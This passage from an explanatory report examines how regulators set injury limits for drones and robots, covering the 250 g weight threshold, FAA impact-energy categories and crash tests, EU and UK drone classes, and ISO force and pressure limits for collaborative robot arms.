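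The 1968 study relied on experiments such as firing small steel balls at animals and crushing the skulls of cadavers. Its data covered objects lighter than 10 g, but it extrapolated to objects of up to 50 kg, such as chunks of concrete. It gave even superficial wounds a 10% chance of death because it assumed that a nuclear war would destroy the health system. The study justified its extrapolation partly by its rough agreement with an older rule of thumb that 80 J is dangerous. The curve's support for the task force's 80 J figure was therefore partly circular.

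Stockwell and Schulman compare the curve with police projectiles such as beanbag rounds, which carry about 160 to 250 J. The curve predicts that these would kill 80% to 95% of the people they hit, but a US Justice Department study of 373 incidents recorded eight deaths and 782 injuries, or about one death per 100 injuries. They take 200 J as the limit, assume that a third of a drone's energy reaches the person, and arrive at a drone weight of 2.2 kg.

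The drag correction is hard to dispute, and it alone nearly doubles the limit. The last step, from 1.1 to 2.2 kg, is less well supported. The task force's 30% figure was for blows to the head, where a falling drone is quite likely to land, while the police data cover injuries in general. The data show that the curve greatly overstates the risk from an average hit, but they don't show that 200 J to the head is safe.

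### A second route to 250 grams

Anders la Cour-Harbo, an engineer at Aalborg University in Denmark, had also arrived at 250 g before the task force met. *Mass threshold for 'harmless' drones* (la Cour-Harbo, 2017) recounts that the Danish transport agency recommended the number in March 2015 on the basis of his research. The EU's aviation safety agency cited a draft of the paper when it proposed 250 g, although Stockwell and Schulman blame the task force for the number's spread to Europe.

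His calculation assumes that the drone hits someone at its top flying speed rather than after a fall. He collected the weights and top speeds of 41 small drones, estimating most of the speeds from videos and his own experience, and fitted a curve to them. According to this curve, a typical 250 g drone flies at about 11 m/s and carries 15 J. He estimates that 14% of drones at this weight are fast enough to exceed 25 J, the energy at which he assumes a hit has a 1% chance of causing serious injury and a 0.1% chance of causing death.

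The table compares his inputs for a drone of exactly 250 g with the task force's. The chance of death in his column is implied by his final result, which accounts for drones that carry more than 25 J.

| Input | Task force | la Cour-Harbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per flight hour | 0.01 | 0.125 |
| Exposed people per m² | 0.00078 | 0.1 |
| Area in which a crash hits a person | 0.02 m² | 0.4 m² |
| Chance that a hit is fatal | 0.3 | 0.0004 |
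| Deaths per flight hour | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

By these figures, la Cour-Harbo's drone hits someone once every 200 flight hours and the task force's once every 6.4 million, but the task force's hits are about 750 times as deadly. Both calculations arrive at 250 g, but they support each other only weakly because they disagree so much about how drones hurt people. Both also draw on the 1968 nuclear war study, since one of the injury thresholds behind la Cour-Harbo's 25 J derives from it.

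His figure for the area of impact is more realistic. The task force counted only the drone's own area, as if a person were a point on the ground, while he counts the person and the drone together. Using 0.4 m² in the task force's formula would raise its result twentyfold, to roughly one death per million flight hours, though many of the extra hits would miss the head. The error about area understates the danger of drones, which partly offsets the error about drag.

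La Cour-Harbo's crash and crowd figures, however, look too pessimistic. Stockwell and Schulman estimated that drones, largely heavier ones, had flown tens of millions of hours by late 2016. One death per 500,000 flight hours would have meant dozens of deaths by then, but they knew of none. La Cour-Harbo himself describes his assumption about crowds as often "grossly conservative".

His target was 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour, to match crewed aviation. By his estimate, a drone of exactly 250 g is 20 times riskier than his target allows. He recommends 250 g anyway because he expects most drones to weigh less. If their weights are spread out below the limit, with as many between 50 and 100 g as between 100 and 200 g, the average risk falls to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. Meeting his target therefore depends on manufacturers not building drones right up to the limit.

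### From registration to flying over people

Until 2021, US drone operators needed a waiver to fly over unsheltered people who were not taking part in the flight. The FAA (2021) changed this with a rule whose lightest category covers drones that weigh up to 0.55 pounds, including everything attached to them, and have no exposed propellers that would cut skin. Heavier drones can also fly over people, but only in categories that require evidence about injuries or reliability.

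Many commenters thought 0.55 pounds was too low and called it an outdated stopgap. They proposed limits between 0.70 and 8 pounds, and 1 pound was a popular choice. DJI and others pointed out that the task force had not meant 0.55 pounds as an operating limit. Boeing supported the weight limit but wanted to add a limit on impact energy, and another commenter suggested a speed limit of 10 to 15 mph.

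The FAA replied that it had not relied on the task force alone. A later committee on very small drones had recommended the same weight after considering the task force's warning, and the FAA had done its own analysis. It also argued that pilots can check their compliance by weighing the drone, whereas a limit on speed or energy would require a way to prove that a drone meets it. Choosing a limit usually involves this trade-off between how easy it is to check and how closely it relates to the harm.

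The later committee's advice adds less than it seems to, because according to la Cour-Harbo the committee took its 250 g figure from the task force. It is also unclear whether the exception for safety concerns applies, since the new category relaxed a ban instead of tightening one.

Flying over people also raises the density of exposed people, which is the input that varies most. The task force assumed one exposed person in every 1,280 m². If a drone flies over a park with one person in every 10 m², the density la Cour-Harbo uses, the task force's formula gives one death per 167,000 flight hours, about 128 times the risk it had judged acceptable.

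The FAA says that its lightest category limits the risk of injury regardless of population density. This makes sense only if a hit is much less dangerous than the task force assumed, because few regulators would let a drone fly over a busy park if it had a 30% chance of killing anyone it hit on the head. If Stockwell and Schulman are right about drag, letting these drones fly over people is much easier to defend, but so is a higher weight limit. Either way, the 2015 calculation does not justify using 250 g as the limit for flying over people.

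### Drones built to fit the limit

Three years after its employees argued for 2 kg, DJI launched the Mavic Mini, a drone that weighed 249 g. In Japan, where the legal line was then 200 g, it sold a 199 g version. *UK drone rules change January 1, 2026*, a guide from the drone retailer heliguy, lists eight DJI models in the lightest European class, for drones under 250 g. They include several generations of the Mini and the newer Neo and Flip lines.

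Whether this makes people safer depends on what manufacturers would have built otherwise. A company that trims a 400 g drone to 249 g reduces the harm the drone can do, which is the purpose of a weight limit. But a company that would have sold a 150 g drone may add 99 g of battery or camera. La Cour-Harbo's average assumes that drones are spread across the weights below the limit. If all of them weighed just under 250 g, his method would give about 70 times that average.

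A manufacturer can also add speed without breaking the limit. La Cour-Harbo left specialized fast drones out of his data because most toy drones are slower, and suggested that regulators might have to exclude the fast ones from the exemption. A 249 g drone flying at 30 m/s (67 mph) has 112 J of kinetic energy, more than the 80 J that the task force started from.

Drones built to just under the weight limit also leave almost no room for safety equipment. The FAA's limit of 0.55 pounds is 249.5 g, so the owner of a 249 g drone with sharp propellers has half a gram left for the propeller guards that the lightest category may require. In the UK, drones have had to carry a green flashing light at night since January 2026. Heliguy notes that an added light counts towards the drone's weight and could move it into a stricter class.

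A drone's weight is also easier to change than a sidewalk robot's. An owner can clip on a bigger battery or a small package in seconds. The FAA's limit applies from takeoff to landing and includes any cargo, but an inspector who weighs the drone in the shop can't tell what it will carry in the air.

### The UK's move to 100 grams

In its *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025), the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) concluded that 250 g may have been an appropriate dividing line in the past but no longer is, because many "highly capable" drones below it can now pose safety and security risks. The FAA had already predicted in 2021 that lighter and stiffer materials would improve the performance of the smallest drones and could make their propellers more dangerous.

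British rules distinguish between a Flyer ID, which a pilot gets by passing a free online test, and an Operator ID, which registers the person responsible for the drone. The changes took effect on January 1, 2026:

| Weight | Needed before 2026 | Needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 g | Operator ID if it had a camera and was not a toy | Neither |
| 100 g to under 250 g, no camera | Neither | Flyer ID |
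| 100 g to under 250 g, with camera | Operator ID unless it was a toy | Both |
| 250 g and above | Both | Both |

The CAA had proposed requiring the test for all drones under 250 g, while asking whether to exempt the very lightest. It gave two main reasons besides the drones' growing abilities. First, pilots did not know the rules well. In a survey, only 21% of drone users mentioned the 400-foot height limit without prompting. Second, the old exemption for toys was confusing, because whether a drone counted as a toy could depend on whether its packaging appealed to children, which is harder to determine than its weight.

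About 70% of those who gave a view opposed extending the test to lighter drones, mostly because they thought the risk was too low to justify it. But model aircraft flyers sent 77% of the online responses. Average support for the proposals to extend the test and to set a minimum weight was 14% among model flyers and 46% among other respondents. The CAA went ahead, and estimates in *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* that the change could affect up to 500,000 people.

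These reasons have little to do with how hard a drone hits someone. The CAA's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2023) lists people using drones to scout targets for crime, carry illegal substances into restricted sites, film crime scenes and schools, and stalk or harass others. Police received 18,290 reports of drone flights that raised a legal, nuisance, criminal or safety concern between November 2020 and October 2023. That total covers drones of every weight, so it does not show how many reports involved light ones.

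A drone's weight is a poor guide to these harms. A drone too light to injure anyone can still film through a bedroom window, and a light drone near a runway may close an airport before anyone knows its weight. According to an early draft of la Cour-Harbo's paper, Danish lawmakers had left the 250 g exemption out of a drone law years earlier because of privacy concerns. A later Danish law adopted it.

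The UK therefore regulates drones by whether they have a camera as well as by weight. From 2028, camera drones of 100 g or more will also need Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and location in flight. The CAA compares it to a digital number plate. Heavier classes of new drones have needed Remote ID since January 2026.

These duties help the police find a drone's owner, as long as the owner has registered and has not tampered with the transmitter, but they don't limit what the drone can do. The rules also became looser for camera drones under 100 g. Their owners used to have to register unless the drone counted as a toy, and now need neither ID, because the CAA considers that these drones pose only limited safety and security risks.

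## Drones over people: limits on impact energy

A drone that weighs more than 250 grams can still fly over people in the United States if its maker or owner shows that a crash would not injure them too severely. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) requires that any injury from a Category 2 drone be less severe than the injury a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 J) of kinetic energy to a person.

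Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (34 J) but bars the drone from flying over open-air gatherings. Elsewhere, it may pass over people but not linger, unless the site is closed and everyone there knows that a drone may be overhead.

Category 4 has no injury limit. It covers drones that have an airworthiness certificate and whose operating limits don't forbid flight over people. The FAA issues the certificate after examining an aircraft's design and reliability. It added this category after commenters complained that its proposal ignored how often drones fail.

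### Limiting the injury instead of the energy

The FAA capped the severity of injury a drone may cause, rather than capping the drone's own kinetic energy at 15 J, because drones bend, break and glance off on impact and so usually transfer only part of their energy.

The FAA calculated that a DJI Phantom 3, a camera drone that weighs about 1.2 kg, would in one orientation have to hit someone's head with 176 J to do as much harm as a rigid object does with 15 J. To match the harm from a rigid object at 34 J, it would need 298 J.

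Ignoring air resistance, a 1.2 kg drone such as the Phantom 3 gains 15 J by falling 1.3 metres and 176 J by falling 15 metres. Under a 15 J cap on kinetic energy, it could hover no more than 1.3 metres above people's heads. The injury limit would allow about 15 metres, or slightly more because air slows the fall.

A parachute also reduces impact energy by slowing the drone's fall. *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation* (Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues, 2017) takes 18 feet per second (5.5 m/s) as the slowest descent that a drone parachute can reliably achieve. At that speed a drone has 15 J of kinetic energy per kilogram. Even if it transferred all that energy to the person it hit, it could weigh up to about 1 kg in Category 2 and 2.25 kg in Category 3. If it crumpled as well as a Phantom 3, the Category 2 figure would be nearly 12 kg, though a drone that large might not crumple in the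 same way.

A soft drone body, like Kletz's material that doesn't burn, works without being triggered. But a parachute has to open while the drone is still high enough for it to slow the fall, so the FAA reviews designs that depend on one.

### The crash tests

The evidence that drones do less harm than rigid objects comes mainly from ASSURE, a group of universities doing drone research for the FAA. In its first study, Arterburn and colleagues ran 24 collisions between a Phantom 3 and the head of a crash-test dummy the size of an average man. They dropped the drone straight down, tilted the dummy to simulate angled falls, and used a pendulum to push the drone horizontally into the dummy's forehead.

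Sensors in the dummy recorded forces and accelerations, which the researchers converted into chances of injury using car safety research. That research rates injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). Level 3 counts as serious and includes being knocked unconscious for one to six hours. None of the collisions implied more than a 12.5% chance of an injury at level 3 or above.

Car makers use these dummies to study much more violent crashes, so the dummy might simply have failed to register a weaker blow. To check, the researchers dropped steel and wood of the same weight as the drone onto its head, with almost the same energy:

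| | Phantom 3 | Wood | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a head injury at level 2 or above | Under 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Average chance of a neck injury at level 3 or above | Under 12.5% | 66% | 67% |
| Estimated energy needed to fracture a skull | 245 J | 31 J | 31 J |

The difference clearly showed in the dummy's measurements. The 245 J in the last row is less certain than the other figures for the drone, because none of the drone impacts was hard enough to fracture a skull. The researchers extended a straight line from their results to the lowest force that had broken a skull in earlier laboratory tests. Allowing for the scatter in their data lowered the estimate to 174 J. Even at that energy, the older curves for falling debris would have predicted almost certain death from a blow to the head or chest.

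Small differences in aim greatly changed the results. In three horizontal collisions at the same speed, the head's peak acceleration was 25, 43 and 61 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the mildest collision, the drone hit slightly off center and rotated away. A single energy figure for a drone model therefore applies to only one kind of hit, and a regulator has to decide which kind to test.

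*UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019* (Arterburn, Olivares and Bolte, 2021) reports on a larger study, which ASSURE first released in 2019. According to the FAA, the team ran more than 512 impact tests and simulations with 16 drones and various other objects, weighing from 0.75 to 13.2 pounds (0.34 to 6 kg). They started with dummies, then used human cadavers to check the injury thresholds from the dummy tests.

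The FAA had asked how much energy a drone transfers to a person, but this turned out to be hard to measure. According to ASSURE's *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation Phase II*, the researchers instead compared the drone's energy just before impact with the acceleration it caused. One of their main measures was the Head Injury Criterion, a score from car crash testing:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × A²·⁵

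Here A is the head's average acceleration, in g, between times t₁ and t₂. The tester picks the two times that give the highest score, and in the version used here they can be at most 15 milliseconds apart.

The exponent explains why soft drones do so well. If a drone's flexible arms spread the same change in the head's speed over twice as long, still within the 15 milliseconds, the average acceleration halves and the score falls by about 65%.

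### Where 11 and 25 foot-pounds came from

The two limits are older than the drone tests. The FAA (2019) took the 11 foot-pound limit from its safety rules for commercial space launches, where it is the threshold at which falling debris could seriously injure someone in the open. Both figures also appear in the standards of the Range Commanders Council, whose debris curves go back to the 1968 nuclear war study.

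According to the FAA, an impact of 11 foot-pounds from a rigid object has a "low probability" of causing a serious injury, and one of 25 has a low probability of causing death. It gives no percentage for either. In 2016, an advisory committee had recommended capping the chance of serious injury at 1% in one category and 30% in the next. The FAA replied that nobody could yet link a specific amount of energy to a likelihood of injury.

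The council's own curves, which Arterburn and colleagues reproduce, put the chance of death at 1% for an impact of 39 J to the head or 24 J to the chest, and at 10% for 52 J to the head or 38 J to the chest. On these curves, an impact at the Category 3 benchmark of 34 J has less than a 1% chance of killing someone if it hits the head, but a chance of between 1% and 10% if it hits the chest. The curves probably overstate the danger, judging by the police projectiles in the last section.

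Commenters also worried about children and older people. The FAA answered that the 11 foot-pound figure averages the risk across different groups, so the frailest people face a higher risk than average. Arterburn and colleagues, however, say that even in a one-year-old, a falling object with 11 foot-pounds of energy would most likely cause nothing worse than a level 3 injury, which can still mean a fractured skull.

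The advisory committee had also wanted to limit energy per square centimetre of contact. The FAA declined because the area of contact depends on the drone's shape, how it lands and how the person is standing. It added that energy per area is a better predictor of piercing injuries than of blunt ones.

ASSURE called the 11 and 25 foot-pound limits "overly conservative" and asked for limits based on car-safety measures. The FAA replied that a drone can hit someone with far more than 11 foot-pounds and still comply, and that manufacturers may use car-safety measures to show this. The reply addresses the complaint that drones aren't made of steel, but it doesn't settle whether the permitted injury is too mild or too severe. Also, without a percentage for the chance of serious injury, nobody can estimate how many serious injuries a thousand crashes would cause.

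The limits apply to each collision, regardless of how often collisions happen. The FAA assumed that the drone fails and hits someone, then asked how badly that person would be hurt. This avoids guessing the failure rates that made the 250-gram calculation so uncertain, but total harm still grows with the number of flights, which Categories 2 and 3 don't limit.

### How a drone qualifies

To qualify, a drone needs two approvals. The FAA must first accept a "means of compliance", a method for testing the drone. It must then accept a declaration from an applicant, usually the manufacturer, that a particular model passed. The applicant also labels the drone with its category, writes operating instructions and sets up a way to warn owners about defects. Someone who builds a drone at home can apply too.

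In one method, which the FAA itself supplied, the applicant calculates the drone's maximum kinetic energy in level flight or free fall and assumes that all of it transfers to the person. The method is inexpensive but does not account for soft materials. ASSURE objected that under this method "no aircraft with a commercially viable payload" could qualify for Category 2.

The formula for falling drones in the last section supports this objection. Even with a drag coefficient of 1, a 250-gram drone lands with 25 J of energy. Arterburn and colleagues estimated almost the same coefficient, 0.96, from a simulation of airflow around the Phantom. A drone in the lightest category, which needs no impact test, could therefore fail the simplest test for Category 2.

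Most manufacturers need a method that accounts for crumpling. The standards organization ASTM has written several test methods, including one that uses crash-test dummies and another that compares the drone with a rigid object. The FAA expected standards bodies to do the rigid-object tests once, so that each manufacturer would only have to test its own drone.

In its *Final Rule on Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2020), the FAA expected drones to start qualifying for Categories 2 and 3 within 9 to 12 months of the rule taking effect. The rule took effect in April 2021, but it was October 2022 when the manufacturer AgEagle announced that its eBee X, a fixed-wing mapping drone, was the first to qualify. The FAA keeps a public list of accepted declarations, so pilots don't have to rely on the label alone.

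An owner can undo some of this work by adding a heavier camera or replacing a soft part with a stiff one. The pilot is responsible for ensuring that the drone has only the modifications its instructions allow. The FAA also permits drones with several modes, such as one that limits altitude over people and another that doesn't, as long as the pilot can't switch modes by accident. A pilot can still switch on purpose, so the cap on these drones protects only against mistakes.

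### Why propellers needed a separate rule

A drone can pass the impact test and still cut someone badly. Arterburn and colleagues swung a simulated arm covered in artificial skin into a spinning propeller driven by a Phantom 3 motor. All three kinds of propeller they tried cut the skin at a speed equivalent to a Phantom 3 drifting at 1 foot per second (0.3 m/s). A 1.2 kg drone has only about 0.06 J of kinetic energy at that speed, less than half a percent of the Category 2 figure. The motor supplies the energy for the cut, so a limit based on the drone's flight speed and weight doesn't account for it.

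Larger propellers are much more dangerous. The researchers estimate that a rotor's resistance to changes in its spin rises with the fifth power of its diameter, while its maximum rotation speed is inversely proportional to the diameter. Because rotational energy depends on the square of the speed, it rises with the cube of the diameter, so doubling a propeller's width gives it about eight times the energy. The researchers found two documented deaths from blade cuts, both involving remote-controlled aircraft with rotors almost a metre across.

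The FAA therefore bans exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin in Categories 1, 2 and 3. It originally exempted the lightest drones but reversed that after pilots' groups objected. "Lacerate" means to cut all the way through the skin, so a propeller that only scrapes is allowed. Manufacturers can use guards, soft or folding blades, or a brake that stops the propeller before contact, but the brake must work in every likely type of failure.

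In the laceration tests, the standard guard prevented cuts only until the equivalent of 3.5 feet per second, about the speed of a slow walk. At that point it broke, and the propeller cut the skin. Some commenters warned that guards can make a drone harder to control. The FAA accepted that guards can reduce performance but judged the protection worth it.

It also bans "safety defects", such as batteries that could catch fire and sharp edges that could puncture skin. Each of these rules covers a way of hurting people that the energy limit does not.

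### European and British classes

The European Union sorts new drones into product classes. A drone can qualify for C1, the second-lightest class, if it weighs less than 900 grams or would transfer less than 80 J to a person. According to the FAA, the 2017 proposal for the class limited drones using the 900-gram option to a cruising speed of 18 m/s. A drone at both limits has 146 J of kinetic energy, so it would meet the 80 J test only if it transferred no more than 55% of that energy to a person. It might have to be flexible to do that.

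Europe accepts 80 J, which the US task force in 2015 had assumed gives a 30% chance of death from a blow to the head, while the United States sets its stricter limit at 15 J. Much of the difference arises because the European figure is the energy that the drone transfers, whereas the US figure is the energy of a rigid object used as a benchmark for the injury.

The same collision can meet both limits. Suppose a Phantom 3 hits someone's head with 170 J and transfers 38% of it, which early ASSURE data suggested was possible under certain conditions. The head receives about 65 J, which is below the European limit. By the FAA's comparison of head-injury scores, the impact also does less harm than a rigid object with 15 J.

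Some of the difference between the European and American limits is real, however. The EU's aviation safety agency asked the FAA to adopt 80 J, arguing that the Range Commanders Council's data were too cautious. The FAA refused because raising its figure that far would allow much more severe injuries. It pointed out that C1 drones must also meet requirements for structural strength, navigation and the data link to the pilot, and that Categories 2 and 3 have no such requirements. Europe therefore relies partly on making crashes less likely, while the FAA set its limits by assuming that a crash had already happened.

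The UK's classes resemble the European ones. Since January 2026, new drone models have needed a UK class mark. The CAA gives these weight limits:

| Class | Maximum weight | Where it may fly |
|---|---|---|
| UK0 | Under 250 g | Over people |
| UK1 | Under 900 g | Over people |
| UK2 | Under 4 kg | Near people with an extra pilot certificate, otherwise far from them |
| UK3 and UK4 | Under 25 kg | Far from people |

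The requirements also cover technical functions and safety features. Drones without a class mark have stricter weight limits and can fly over people only if they weigh less than 250 grams.

Until the end of 2027, the UK treats a European class mark as equivalent to its own. After that, an 800-gram drone with only a C1 mark will count as unmarked and lose its permission to fly over people. Its impact energy will be the same, but the UK will no longer accept the manufacturer's European declaration as evidence of how it was built.

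### Larger drones and flights beyond sight

Injury limits become less useful as aircraft get bigger. Arterburn and colleagues note that a crewed aircraft has enough energy to kill almost anyone it hits, so regulators try to prevent crashes. Category 4 applies the same approach to drones. Mechanics must follow the manufacturer's manual or other methods the FAA accepts, and owners must generally keep maintenance records.

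The 2021 rule covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) and does not permit flights beyond the pilot's sight. Companies have had to apply for waivers or exemptions to make such flights. The FAA expected many applicants to use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method that starts with the risk of a particular flight and adds safeguards until the regulator is satisfied. For flights over gatherings, the method calls for airworthiness certification or another safeguard that the regulator accepts.

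In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule to replace most of these individual approvals. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), and drones at the top of that range are far too heavy to meet any limit on impact injury. Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted technical standards, and operators would need either a permit or a certificate.

The proposal did limit a delivery company with a permit to 100 drones in operation, each weighing up to 110 pounds (50 kg). A company that wanted a larger fleet would need a certificate, which brought closer FAA oversight and a formal system for managing safety. The fleet limit is an aggregate limit, which most sidewalk robot laws lack, but it is only a threshold for a company willing to get a certificate.

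## Robots at work and at home: limits on force and speed

Drone rules treat contact with a person as an accident. In some factories, people and robot arms share a workbench, so engineers expect contact and limit how much it can hurt.

For decades, factories kept most robots behind fences. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton robotic cart struck and killed him. It was the first known death caused by a robot. A fence protects anyone who stays outside it, but it takes up space and keeps a worker and a robot from handling the same part.

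One alternative to the fence is "power and force limiting", which lets the robot touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below set values. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes two kinds of measures for limiting them. Padding, rounded shapes and elastic grippers work without being triggered, while force sensors and speed limits depend on the robot's control system.

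### From three numbers to a map of the body

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, originally applied the same limits to the whole human body. Its 2006 edition limited tool speed to 0.25 m/s, power to 80 W and static force to 150 N. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the older limits on contact with robots as guideline values drawn from published literature and random laboratory tests.

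A single force limit can't suit every part of the body or every shape of robot. A push of 150 N, roughly the weight of a 15 kg object, does much less harm to a thigh than to a face. The same push produces a pressure of 3 N/cm² through a flat pad of 50 cm², but 300 N/cm² through a corner of 0.5 cm².

The 2011 edition replaced the three numbers with a risk assessment. In 2016, ISO/TS 15066 provided a table of numerical limits for 12 body regions. A robot must stay within both the pressure and force limits, because a sharp edge can hurt at low force, and a padded robot can damage deeper tissue or knock someone over at low pressure.

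The limits also depend on whether the person can get away. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps part of the body, such as a hand against a table, and keeps pressing. In transient contact, it hits someone who can move away. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots compares the first to clamping and the second to a bump, and notes that people can take much more force in a bump. For most of the body, the specification allows twice as much force in transient contact as in quasi-static contact. It gives no permitted value for transient contact with the skull, forehead or face.

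### Measuring where pain starts

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. According to DGUV, the researchers fixed each volunteer's body in position and pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, raising the load steadily to find when the pressure became painful. They tested 29 places on the body, three times each. DGUV says the volunteers were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. Their pain thresholds varied widely.

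The table uses the third quartile of these thresholds, which is the pressure at which three quarters of the volunteers felt pain, so a contact at the limit would hurt most people slightly.

According to DGUV's guide, the force limits come instead from a review of 180 publications and mark the threshold for injuries milder than the lowest level on the standard injury scale. The doubling for blows also comes from the literature. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, distinguishes these unverified values from those verified in tests on volunteers.

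Researchers in Magdeburg later tested 112 volunteers, using a plunger to clamp them and a swinging pendulum to strike them. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The researchers swung the pendulum slightly faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt, and nobody was injured in the tests.

The last two columns below show the forces at which three quarters of people would feel pain, according to the Magdeburg results for blunt surfaces. Women had lower pain thresholds on some parts of the body, so the figures are for a workforce assumed to be 70% male.

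| Body region | Pressure limit, clamping | Force limit, clamping | Force limit, blow | Pain, clamping | Pain, blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 N/cm² | 65 N | None permitted | 40 N | 70 N |
| Chest | 120–170 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N | 60–80 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 110 N | 220 N | 60 N | 90 N |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 N/cm² | 210 N | 420 N | 60–110 N | 100–180 N |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N | 120–160 N | 250–390 N |
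| Thighs and knees | 220–250 N/cm² | 220 N | 440 N | 140–160 N | 200–270 N |

The force limits for the hands are close to the force at which pain starts, but those for the chest and abdomen are about twice that force or more. Early research suggests that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain does, so a permitted squeeze of the chest would probably hurt without leaving a bruise. The shoulder has less margin, because the table permits a blow of 420 N there, more than four times the 100 N at which most people felt pain.

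The Magdeburg researchers also doubted the Mainz pressures. They tested 11 people with the same plunger design, and the Mainz figures were on average almost three times as high as theirs. For the abdominal muscle, the 90th-percentile pressure was 335 N/cm² in Mainz and 49 N/cm² in Magdeburg. The total force reported in Mainz for that spot was only 36 N, which is hard to reconcile with such a high pressure. The Magdeburg sample was small, but a separate study of 90 men produced figures much closer to Magdeburg's. If those are right, the pressure limits for soft parts of the body allow considerably more than slight pain.

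### From a force to a speed

A programmer needs to know how fast the arm may move. ISO/TS 15066 answers this by combining the collision energy formula with a simple model of the body as a spring. A force F on a spring of stiffness k stores F²/2k of energy. Setting this equal to the collision energy, ½μv², gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

Consider an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, the estimate that Zanella and colleagues criticize, so the arm counts as 12 kg. It treats the chest as a mass of 40 kg with a stiffness of 25 N/mm. The reduced mass μ is then 9.2 kg, and the limit of 280 N allows a speed of

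280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) ≈ 0.58 m/s.

This collision has an energy of 1.6 J, about a tenth of the 15 J benchmark for Category 2 drones in the United States. The same arm gets different speed limits in other situations:

| Contact | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt surface | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Chest, edge with 0.5 cm² of contact | 120 N | 0.25 m/s |
| Hand that can move away | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
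| Hand trapped against a table | 280 N at the peak | 0.30 m/s |

The second row uses the breastbone's pressure limit for a blow, 240 N/cm², and assumes even pressure across the edge. The hand counts as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. A free hand moves aside easily because its mass is low, but a trapped hand cannot, so μ becomes the arm's full 12 kg. The force on a trapped hand must also drop to the clamping limit of 140 N after the first peak. The formula does not include the motor, so the arm has to detect the contact and stop pushing.

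DGUV's guide reports that the risk of clamping a worker's hand or lower arm determines the design in most cases, and that the deciding factor is usually the pressure from the edges of tools and workpieces. So the danger of trapping a worker's fingers often limits how fast the robot can work, even if such an accident would rarely happen.

Because the model is so rough, the guide calls for measurements. A technician fixes a spring-loaded sensor in place and lets the robot hit or squeeze it. The sensor can't move aside, so its reading should be higher than the force of the same bump against a person who can.

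The measurement counts only limits built as safety functions, which must keep working after any single fault. If only the robot's ordinary program keeps it slow, the technician has to switch that restriction off or assume the robot's top speed. This applies the condition that a cap should be placed where the system can't change it. The limits are usually still adjustable, because the same arm needs different ones for different jobs. The guide therefore calls for an access code or a lockable switch, and for new measurements after a program change or a refit. Under the guide, designers should also keep contact with people to a minimum, but there is no limit on the number of contacts per day.

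### What the robot is holding

Nelson Shea asks in Control Design whether a "wimpy" robot that handles a knife can be acceptable beside people. A knife edge 1 cm long and 0.1 mm wide has an area of 0.01 cm². Pressing it against skin with 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, produces 1,000 N/cm², more than three times the highest clamping pressure in the table. This pressure would not show up if the robot arm were tested without the knife.

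The standards therefore require an assessment of the whole application, including the gripper, the workpiece, the path and the task. Under European law, a robot arm on its own is "partly completed machinery". The company that combines it with a tool and a task must assess the risks of the complete system, declare that the system complies and put its own name on the system. DGUV's guide warns that the label "lightweight robot" shows nothing about safety, and that large, angular or heavy workpieces are unsuitable for this kind of work.

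The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 made this approach more explicit. It has one part for robots and another for their applications. According to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, the second part now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* notes that the new edition covers the workpiece and intended use directly, whereas the 2011 edition only implied that they were included. The first part requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few. Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* reports that the US version discourages the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot, because collaboration depends on the application.

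The new edition also brings back a limit on the robot itself, but as a threshold for sorting robots into classes. Very weak robots fall into Class I, and their control systems can meet a lower standard of reliability. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists a new test of how much force such a robot can exert. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II, which keeps the stricter requirements.

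Limits on force and pressure don't protect people from heat or chemicals. An arm moving at 0.1 m/s can tip boiling water over someone without touching them. ISO (2025) excludes dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids from the scope of ISO 10218-2, so a company using a robot to carry them has to deal with those hazards separately.

DGUV's guide prohibits any contact between the robot and a person's eyes or larynx. To prevent it, designers can restrict the space in which the arm moves, direct large movements downwards and add transparent guards if a risk remains. At a workbench, they can keep the robot's range below the height of an adult's head.

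A robot arm that is allowed to move at the height of an adult's hands may be level with a child's face. None of the pain experiments included young children, and ISO (2025) states that ISO 10218-1 does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can reach. A company that moves a factory robot into a kitchen therefore can't assume that the limits will protect everyone there.

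### Toys and personal-care robots

Toys do have an energy limit designed for children. Under the US toy standard, ASTM F963, a projectile with more than 0.08 J of kinetic energy may carry at most 2,500 J per square metre of contact area (0.25 J/cm²). The FAA's objections to limiting energy per area matter less for toys than for drones, because a toy maker can control the shape of a dart and the main concern is piercing or eye injuries.

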